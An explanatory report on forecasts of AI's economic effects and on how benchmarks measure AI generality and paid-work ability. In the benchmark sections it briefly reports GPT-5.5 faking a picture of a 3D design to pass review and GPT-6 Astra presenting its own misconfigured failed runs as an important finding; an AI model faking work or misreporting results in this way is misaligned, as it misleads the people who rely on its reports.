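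The scenarios describe capability, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integration could delay actual use. A capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The economists' combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress is therefore a fairly bold forecast about the technology, but it does not measure how many firms will use it. AI experts gave the same two scenarios 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%.

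In 2025 LEAP's experts had been more optimistic about a similar set of scenarios, giving the rapid one 23% on average and the slow one 28%. However, these figures may not be probabilities, because LEAP asked its experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, as a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, pointed out. Suppose an expert is almost certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of panellists to call it rapid. She should answer 20% for the rapid scenario, although she thinks it has almost no chance of happening.

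### Why economists expect such small effects

In Karger and colleagues' study, the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports the economists' median forecast that labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) will fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing.

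The Forecasting Research Institute's study summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the reasons economists gave. Some noted that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of power and chips, or thought that trade wars and an ageing population would offset part of what AI adds.

A small chance of rapid progress also adds little to an overall forecast unless the economist expects enormous effects from it, and the median economist does not. If progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast is growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, one point above their overall forecast. Multiplying that point by a 14% probability adds only 0.14 points. (Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the size is about right.)

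The economists expect rapid AI progress to have a larger effect on work. In that scenario, their median forecast for labour force participation in 2030 is 59.1%. This is 1.9 percentage points below their overall forecast, or about 5 million fewer people. Their median forecast for 2050 is 55%, and they attribute about half of the fall by then to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050.

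Growth of 3.5% is very modest for a world in which machines surpass people at most tasks. Economists gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in that scenario, and some thought that social unrest or mass withdrawal from work could reduce output. But even 7% is well below the 18% or 30% given by growth models that assume AI can do everything people do.

### What the disagreement is about

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it will arrive. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, whose collection of growth estimates had suggested that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement.

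An invented example shows how this can happen. Two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.7%. Two other economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 1% and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 3.0%. The first pair's forecasts are closer together, even though their estimates of the chance of rapid progress differ by a factor of three.

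The scenarios do not specify the speed of adoption, so an economist who expects firms to take decades to use capable AI will forecast small effects. Some of the disagreement about effects that the study found is therefore probably disagreement about adoption. If so, better test results for the next models will do little to reduce it, because many economists already expect better models.

### Forecasts about jobs

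The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, run by the public forecasting site Metaculus, has a lower central forecast for employment than the economists do. In a version from October 2026, the median forecast put American employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Anyone can take part, and the contributors include five forecasters with strong records, who must explain their reasoning.

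These forecasts cover every cause of job losses, including recessions. For comparison, Metaculus cites official projections that employment will grow by about 3% over the decade. The gap between the forecasts and the official projections by 2035 is about seven percentage points, or roughly 11 million jobs in a country with about 160 million people in work. Metaculus forecasters' central expectation for 2035 is close to the effect economists expect AI to have by 2050 if progress is rapid.

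One forecaster on the site argues that job losses may come slowly even when a technology is clearly better. Digital photography had made photo-processing work largely obsolete by 2010, but employment in the occupation still took five years to fall by half. New firms built around AI would also need time to displace older ones.

In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of at least 4%. The experts did not forecast AI's effect separately, so the slower growth they expected could have other causes.

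### What company leaders have predicted

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates:

| Who | When | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
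| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI may have all of people's cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | August 2025 | AI and robots will replace all jobs (he called another person's forecast "about right") | 2030 |

Altman's prediction is the only one whose date has fully passed. Agents entered some workplaces in 2025, and developers at the software company in He and colleagues' study were already producing more code. But at the turn of the year, most executives in the four-country survey saw no effect on their firm's productivity. Altman was right if he meant some companies, but the typical company saw no material change.

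Amodei's January prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true, but the earlier of his two dates looks wrong because no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in its November 2026 test. His unemployment prediction has a later deadline, but it is for a much larger change than economists expect. Their median forecast for unemployment in the rapid scenario is only 6%.

Company leaders see their own models before outsiders do, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they also have a strong interest in persuading investors that AI will soon do a great deal of paid work. Most of them have not published probabilities, which makes their forecasts hard to compare with others. Amodei's "could", for example, might mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, so it is hard to say how far he disagrees with anyone else.

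### AI Futures and the length of tasks

In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The project's members have since moved to later dates. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who worked on the scenario, says he mostly defers to the group's current timelines and prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He says that even in 2025 he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as they do in the scenario.

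The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In May 2026 the research organisation METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability.

At the group's rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks five or six months later, in late 2026. LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to reach them in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. This disagreement will be settled sooner than most in the field. Completing eight-hour software tasks is still far from doing a day's work in an accounts department, where the instructions are less clear and a mistake may not show up for weeks.

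### How to combine Alexander's probabilities

Alexander estimates capability and adoption separately. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap, the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, will last less than three years, and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.

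One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought a 25% chance of such AI by 2027 meant a 25% chance that knowledge-work employment would be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet against it. Other readers replied that the diffusion gap would delay any collapse. They multiplied 25% by 25% to get about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by 2030.

That calculation covers only one path, in which the AI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap lasts under three years. The AI could also arrive in 2028 and spread in two years, or arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half years to spread. If we spread Alexander's probabilities evenly within each of his intervals and treat the two stages as independent, the total probability across all paths is about 8%.

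The stages may not be independent. AI that improves very quickly might also be very good at installing itself, which would make a short gap more likely after an early arrival. But early arrival could also catch regulators and firms unprepared, which would make the gap longer. If the stages are not assumed to be independent, Alexander's figures are compatible with a probability anywhere from 0% to 25% for this path.

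The medians also can't be added, so 2034 plus ten years does not mean that Alexander expects AI to do half of knowledge-work jobs by 2044. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, but the median for the whole project is 13 years, because five of the nine possible combinations include at least one 12-year stage.

Based on Alexander's figures, the chance by the end of 2044 is between about 32% and 57% if the stages are independent. The range is wide because he gives no 75% point for the diffusion gap. He thinks that by then AI would have changed so much else that the idea of diffusion would no longer apply.

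His single most likely scenario is earlier than 2044. AI reaches his threshold in 2031, and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. The most likely outcome can come well before the median when long delays are possible. All his dates assume no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop, so his unconditional dates should be later.

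### How the forecasts have done so far

According to FRED Blog, AI assisted 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The experts' forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore almost certainly too low, though their forecast of 8% for the end of 2027 looks much more plausible. The table extrapolates the growth since the third quarter of 2024 in two simple ways.

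| Assisted share of US work hours | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rise in percentage points each quarter | 8.2% | 12% |
| Same percentage growth each quarter | 9.1% | 19% |
| LEAP experts' median | 8% | 18% |

The experts' forecast for 2030 is close to what steady percentage growth would produce. The public's forecast of 10% would require growth to slow from its present pace, even when measured in percentage points.

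The experts deserve less credit for this than the table suggests. They saw a baseline of 2%, and reaching 8% from there by the end of 2027 requires growth of about 11% a quarter, while actual growth has been about 6%. If they were thinking in terms of growth, they expected AI use to spread much faster than it has, and a baseline that was too low happened to offset the error.

By contrast, their forecasts of capability were too low. In the summer of 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 55% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2027, and 75% by the end of 2030. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance that AI would solve more than 93% by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the harder fourth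 tier. The model can presumably solve nearly all of the easier problems too, so AI seems to have made, in about a year, progress that the typical expert thought unlikely by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark results also outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations in a forecasting round from late 2025. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

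AI has therefore improved much faster than the experts expected, but people don't use it for much more of their work than the experts expected. This fits both the slow case and the fast one, in which adoption jumps only once a system can do whole jobs. It is unusually easy to train AI on mathematics because a computer can often check the answer, so AI's unexpectedly fast progress there may overstate how much it has improved at office work.

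### What a missed forecast would mean

A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because half of all outcomes should fall outside an expert's 50% ranges even if those ranges are well calibrated. Ten misses on ten AI questions are not necessarily ten separate mistakes either, since one unexpected advance could cause all of them. The direction of the misses is more informative. If capability keeps exceeding the forecasts but AI-assisted work hours do not, the experts have probably underestimated the delay between the two.

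If the survey shows AI assisting with only 9% of working hours at the end of 2030, firms may have found little use for it, or they may have handed whole tasks to agents, whose work nobody reports as assisted hours. Metaculus forecasters also suggest that respondents may think only of chatbots and overlook the AI in their ordinary software. Even an accurate figure of 18% could mislead, if millions of people used AI for small jobs but no firm changed how it worked.

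If AI adoption falls short of the forecasts, one LEAP question should help explain why. At the end of 2030, the experts will vote on which of nine barriers, including unreliability, regulation and the difficulty of integration, significantly slowed adoption compared with what people expected in 2025. The result would still be the opinion of the same experts who made the forecasts, so it would be worth checking against firms' own records.

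Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2034. If it does not exist by the end of 2027, he would not be wrong, but he should expect it later. On his current figures, the chance by 2034 would fall to 33%, and the even-odds date would move to about 2040, unless he had learned something else that pointed to an earlier date.

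## What would show that AI systems are becoming more general?

Some recent results suggest that AI systems are becoming more general. The best score on a set of unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026. The share of real freelance projects that AI could finish to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Yet none of the models that Epoch AI tested in November met the standard it sets for its own employees. Some of this progress could also have come from training models on more kinds of task, which might not make the models better at unfamiliar ones.

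### Three ways to measure generality

One approach is to list people's mental abilities and check how many of them an AI system matches. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper lists ten abilities, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of research on mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 would count as AGI.

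| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total score is a poor guide to today's best systems, but its zero for storing memories is still instructive. If a clerk at a wholesaler tells an AI system in March how one supplier bills in December, the system needs access to that information in December. Developers usually work around the problem by letting the system search old files or by giving it a long document to read at the start of each job. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue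 that they fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. The wholesaler may not care how the system gets the information, as long as it pays the supplier the right amount.

A total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore penalises uneven profiles. One way to do this is to replace the ordinary average with a more general one:

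score = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Each *x* is the system's score on one ability, as a fraction of the maximum. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average and GPT-5 gets 57%. When *p* is 0.5, it gets 49%. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean and GPT-5's score falls to zero, because one of its abilities, storing memories, is at zero. With a single point for that ability, its ordinary average would be 58% and its geometric mean 49%. A large jump in this kind of score may therefore reflect a very small improvement.

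François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, objected to counting skills at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data, so what matters is how efficiently a system learns something new. A simplified version of his formula is:

learning efficiency = difficulty of the new task / (prior knowledge + experience)

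Difficulty here means how much a task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose a clerk learns a new firm's invoice codes from 20 examples, and an AI system needs 20,000 to do equally well. A test of skill would score them equally because it doesn't count the examples each one needed. The formula is hard to apply to commercial models because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

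The remaining approach is to measure the share of paid work a system can complete. This is closest to what employers want to know, and the RAND study defines AGI in the same way. It differs from measuring how much money AI makes; Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

The three measures can give very different results for the same worker or system:

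| | Breadth of ability | Learning efficiency | Paid work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright school-leaver in her first week at work | High | High | Low |
| A program that only codes invoices | Low | Low | High for one task |
| A hypothetical AI trained on thousands of examples of every office task | Fairly high | Low | High |

GPT-5, a real example, scored 57% for breadth when no AI agent could complete more than 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. The hypothetical AI in the last row matters more for forecasts. It could be used in most offices without learning efficiently, but its developer would have to collect new examples whenever the work changed.

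### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Workers in those occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

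The best model in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*). With the same share of ties, two equally good professionals would each get 57%. The experts preferred the AI's work more than twice as often as the professional's. In *The GDPval leaderboard*, Mercor, a company that runs its own AI tests, lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, but it may have graded them differently.

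Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score would not show that AI can do these jobs. Each task comes with a complete brief and only the files it requires, and the system has one attempt. An employee has to find out what the client wants, ignore irrelevant files, follow company policy and respond to criticism. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, as programmers with coding agents now do. Their argument makes a high score weaker evidence for automation, but a low score is still evidence against it, because a system that fails with a complete brief will probably fail with a vague one.

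The Remote Labor Index uses longer jobs, which real clients had already paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings and web apps, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the original. When the test began, the best agent managed this for 2.5% of projects. The best result was 4% in February 2026 and 16.1% eight months after the start.

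Better software around the models may account for part of the rise. In the first runs, each project had a one-hour limit, and the computers lacked much of the software that the jobs needed. The team later fixed both problems, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the team now runs each model in the strongest commercial agent software for its model family. The latest figure is therefore a better guide to what customers can get, but it makes improvement in the models themselves harder to measure.

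The team uses human judges because AI judges miss too much. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a convincing picture of a 3D design. A judge could discover this only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, and AI judges can't yet reliably operate the software needed to do this.

Epoch AI's Automation Reports measure AI systems against the standard an employer sets for its own staff. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed every one (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to 11 tasks, including graphic design, coding and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet.

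Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a manager would reject or revise every piece of work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who trusted its report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that all six models fell short again in the November round. The reports cover few tasks at one unusual employer, so the exact percentages will not carry over to, say, a wholesaler. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score could stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

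| Test | Human time per task | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Evaluators rate the work at least as good as a freelancer's | 16.1% (mid-2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Not reported here | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No model passed (November 2026) |

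These tests also leave out much of the work people do. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval covers 47.8% of the activities that make up people's jobs, more than any other test in the comparison. All the tests together cover 56.5%, so even perfect scores on every one would leave more than two-fifths of those activities untested.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring what Chollet had in mind. It places an AI system in a series of simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The system must work them out by trial and error, and to get a full score it must finish about as efficiently as people do. The games require almost no knowledge of the world. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a minimal test of how agents handle novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which they also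 have to do in real work.

People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best AI model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize gave Astra two scores, depending on the software used to run it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model has available during a long game.

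ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. If better notes about earlier moves are enough to raise Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, it can probably work out most of the rules but loses track of what it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call OpenAI's features another contortion. If the same features, unchanged, also help Astra with month-end closes and legal research, customers get a more general system, but if OpenAI has to adjust them for every new kind of job, the 99.9% mostly reflects its engineers' work.

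Developers may also have trained on similar games once they saw what the test was like. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores private, which makes them hard to memorise, but practice on similar games could still help. AI's learning was less impressive in another test, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described in August. AI repeatedly played a long, complicated board game. It played fairly well from the start but had shown little or no improvement with practice.

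### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be before AI becomes unreliable at it. METR gives AI agents many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives an *h* of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. An early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours in tests in March 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its test set contains too few long tasks.

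A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a firm can hand over two days' work and forget about it. At 80% reliability, the limit for Mythos was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The curve through those two points implies much shorter tasks at the reliability most employers would want:

| Reliability | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 95% | About 29 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

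The last two rows are extrapolations, and real failures may not follow such a smooth curve. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the same calculation gives shorter 95% and 99% horizons.

Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found horizons of an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests where AI had to operate ordinary software through a screen. METR thought that poor tools might explain some of the gap. AI has since improved at using computers. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that both models score about 73% on OSWorld 2, a test of this skill, though that percentage does not translate into a time horizon. A long horizon in software is good evidence of progress in software, but little evidence of breadth until other kinds of work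 have similar horizons.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even in apparently unrelated subjects. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many tests into a single index of capability. The index rose closely in step with METR's time horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale, until AI became too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

Psychologists long ago found a similar pattern in people, which they summarise with a single factor, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using that work. If AI has something like *g*, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at jobs that no developer had in mind.

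Another possible explanation, from Epoch AI, is that developers collect training data for each subject separately because they want every release to look better in every subject. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in accounting, and 25, 45, 60 and 85 in law. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.995. The developer could produce this result by working on both subjects for each release, even if nothing the models learned in law helped them with accounting.

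Comparing models released in the same month removes most of the shared upward trend in scores. In Journal du Net's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, Astra leads by 12 points on scientific research tasks and 10 on business automation. Fable leads by nearly 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it suggests that how well a model does in each subject depends on its developer's choices as well as any general ability.

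If a shared ability explains the gains across subjects, scores in subjects that developers have neglected should rise almost as fast as scores elsewhere, whereas they should barely move if the gains come from separate training for each subject. Four signs would help to distinguish these explanations: success on work absent from training, less engineering for each new use, a narrower gap between a system's best and worst domains, and reliable completion of whole jobs.

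### Success on work absent from training

There is already some evidence that AI systems are becoming more general. Models have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from an unnamed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI concludes that the models' reasoning is already quite flexible, but that nobody knows how far it extends to work where success is hard to check.

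Robotics may be a more striking case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated test of a two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says the model is also skilled at tasks it was never explicitly trained on. According to the company's announcement, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots.

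If a language model really learned to control robots mainly from other kinds of training, that would be strong evidence of generality. But the word "explicitly" does not rule out training on similar simulators, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Progress on famous games is weaker evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Players have published many guides to that game, so the models did not have to discover how to win without help.

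The testing company Artificial Analysis raised the share of its main index based on hidden questions from 20% to 45% in 2026 to prevent models from memorising answers, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. But developers can still train models on thousands of questions of the same type. A better test of generality would use a type of work that did not exist during training.

Accountants could test for generality by inventing a country with its own tax and bookkeeping rules after a model's release, then comparing the model's work under those rules with equally difficult work under real ones. If one model scored 90% under real rules and 60% under invented ones, and its successor scored 95% and 90%, the gap would have shrunk from 30 points to 5. Better training data on real accounting could not easily explain the smaller gap. The accountants would need to invent a new country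 for each round of testing, because developers could train on the old one.

### Less engineering for each new use

A more general system should need fewer special instructions, tools and examples before it can start a new kind of work. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's advice that prompts written for its older models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5, and that users may get better results by deleting some of them. But Anthropic sells the model, and its advice is for people who had already set up an earlier one, not for firms starting from nothing.

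Other results show that AI systems still benefit from added features and special configuration. OpenAI's features added 37 points to Astra's score in the ARC-AGI-3 games. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a version configured for lawyers did better on legal work than the general GPT-6.2 Astra. If special configuration stopped helping in many fields, that would be a good sign that the general model no longer needed it.

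Users may also do less engineering because the developer does more. Mowshowitz reports that the standing instructions for Claude Fable 5.2 are about 950,000 characters long, longer than most novels. A wholesaler benefits from those instructions without writing any of them, so adoption could speed up without the underlying model becoming more general. To distinguish greater generality from more work by the developer, researchers could give an old and a new model the same bare tools and one-page brief, then record how many hours an engineer needs to get each to an acceptable standard. They would have to repeat the test in fields where the developer has no ready-made product.

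### A narrower gap between best and worst

GPT-4's scores on the ten abilities ranged from 0 to 8, and GPT-5's from 0 to 10, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores widened while the total doubled. But GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one, so most of the weakest areas improved. A single number for the gap would not show both changes.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at MIT, examined whether AI improves in "crashing waves", suddenly becoming good at a few tasks, or "rising tides", gradually improving at many. Workers made more than 17,000 judgements of AI's output on over 3,000 tasks from their own occupations. The study found little sign of crashing waves. This is some of the broadest evidence available, but it covers only tasks that people can do in text, which excludes several of AI's weakest areas. Gradual improvement would also leave the gap between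 AI's strongest and weakest tasks unchanged if AI improved equally at all of them.

Current models remain very uneven. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. That is one person's assessment, though he says most reactions he has seen were negative. This weakness is serious in office work, where nobody supplies a full brief. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a related omission in the ten-ability definition, which does not state whether a system has to do anything without a prompt, as a good clerk does when he notices a missing invoice before anyone asks.

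The gap can shrink simply because tests have a maximum score. Once a model scores 100% in mathematics, its measured lead there cannot grow, and any progress elsewhere narrows the gap. Time horizons have no such maximum, but whether the gap grows can then depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the horizon for coding rises from 16 to 64 hours while that for computer use rises from 10 to 40 minutes, coding's horizon is still 96 times as long, but the difference has grown from about 16 hours to 63.

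Developers can also target weaknesses that a well-known test has exposed. This makes the system more useful and widens the range of tasks it does well, but it gives much less reason to expect progress in untested fields, such as the work activities that existing benchmarks leave out. Testers could pick several neglected fields at random after each release and track the lowest scores among them.

### Reliable completion of whole jobs

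A whole job includes finding out what is wanted, gathering information, doing the work, noticing mistakes and responding to changes. The Automation Reports and the Remote Labor Index each test part of this, and AI still fails most of the time on both. Results are similar for legal work. The best score listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is 27.4% on 1,749 legal tasks, which the legal software company Harvey helped build. The tasks are graded on finished documents such as memos. OpenAI claims large gains for GPT-6.2 Astra on another version of the test.

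Consistency matters too. On a test of financial analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI. The model probably gets some questions right nearly every time and often fails on others, though a 91% chance of success on each attempt would produce the same result if every question were equally hard. An employer could work with uneven performance if it knew in advance which questions the model often fails.

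A firm can also get a whole job done reliably without a more general system. Suppose the wholesaler makes all its suppliers use one invoice format, stops accepting unusual discounts and sends every dispute to a person. AI might then handle every remaining invoice correctly because the wholesaler has removed the hard parts. This is a normal part of integration and could be an excellent business decision, but it changes the job rather than making the AI more general. A specialised system could also master one job, as Waymo's cars do with driving in the cities they serve.

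To show generality, the same system would have to do several very different jobs, with the work left roughly as people did it before. Testers would need to run each job for months, count every human correction and include the failures. Epoch AI expects more tests to be repeated case studies, and points to Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. One café could succeed largely because of its location or helpful staff. If the same agent then ran a warehouse and a dental practice equally well, with no new software for either, it would be much less likely that its success came from training for the test.

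## What can usage records say about generality?

Tests of generality use tasks that researchers have chosen. AI companies also hold records of the work that customers bring to their systems, and these show use spreading across more kinds of task. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, on average across 74 countries, the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% of work requests to ChatGPT in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. However, usage records are much weaker evidence of how general AI is than of what people do with it. These figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so ChatGPT would look more versatile if programmers had merely switched to Codex.

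### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler gives Claude a supplier's contract and asks which payments are late. Anthropic can turn that conversation into economic data in four steps:

1. Anthropic draws a sample. For *Learning curves*, a report in its Economic Index series, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. They came from its consumer app, Claude.ai, and from its API, the connection through which developers build Claude into other software.
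2. Claude reads each anonymised transcript and answers set questions about it. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) lists what these cover, including whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, how much Claude decided by itself, and whether it succeeded.
3. A classifier matches the conversation to the closest task in O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. The clerk's question would probably count as a bookkeeping task.
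4. Anthropic counts the conversations for each task and divides by the total. If 2,000 of the million match the clerk's task, its share is 0.2%.

Anthropic can then link each task to the occupations that normally involve it and to their wages. The calculation doesn't use the clerk's own job, so a sales manager who asked the same question would also count as doing bookkeeping.

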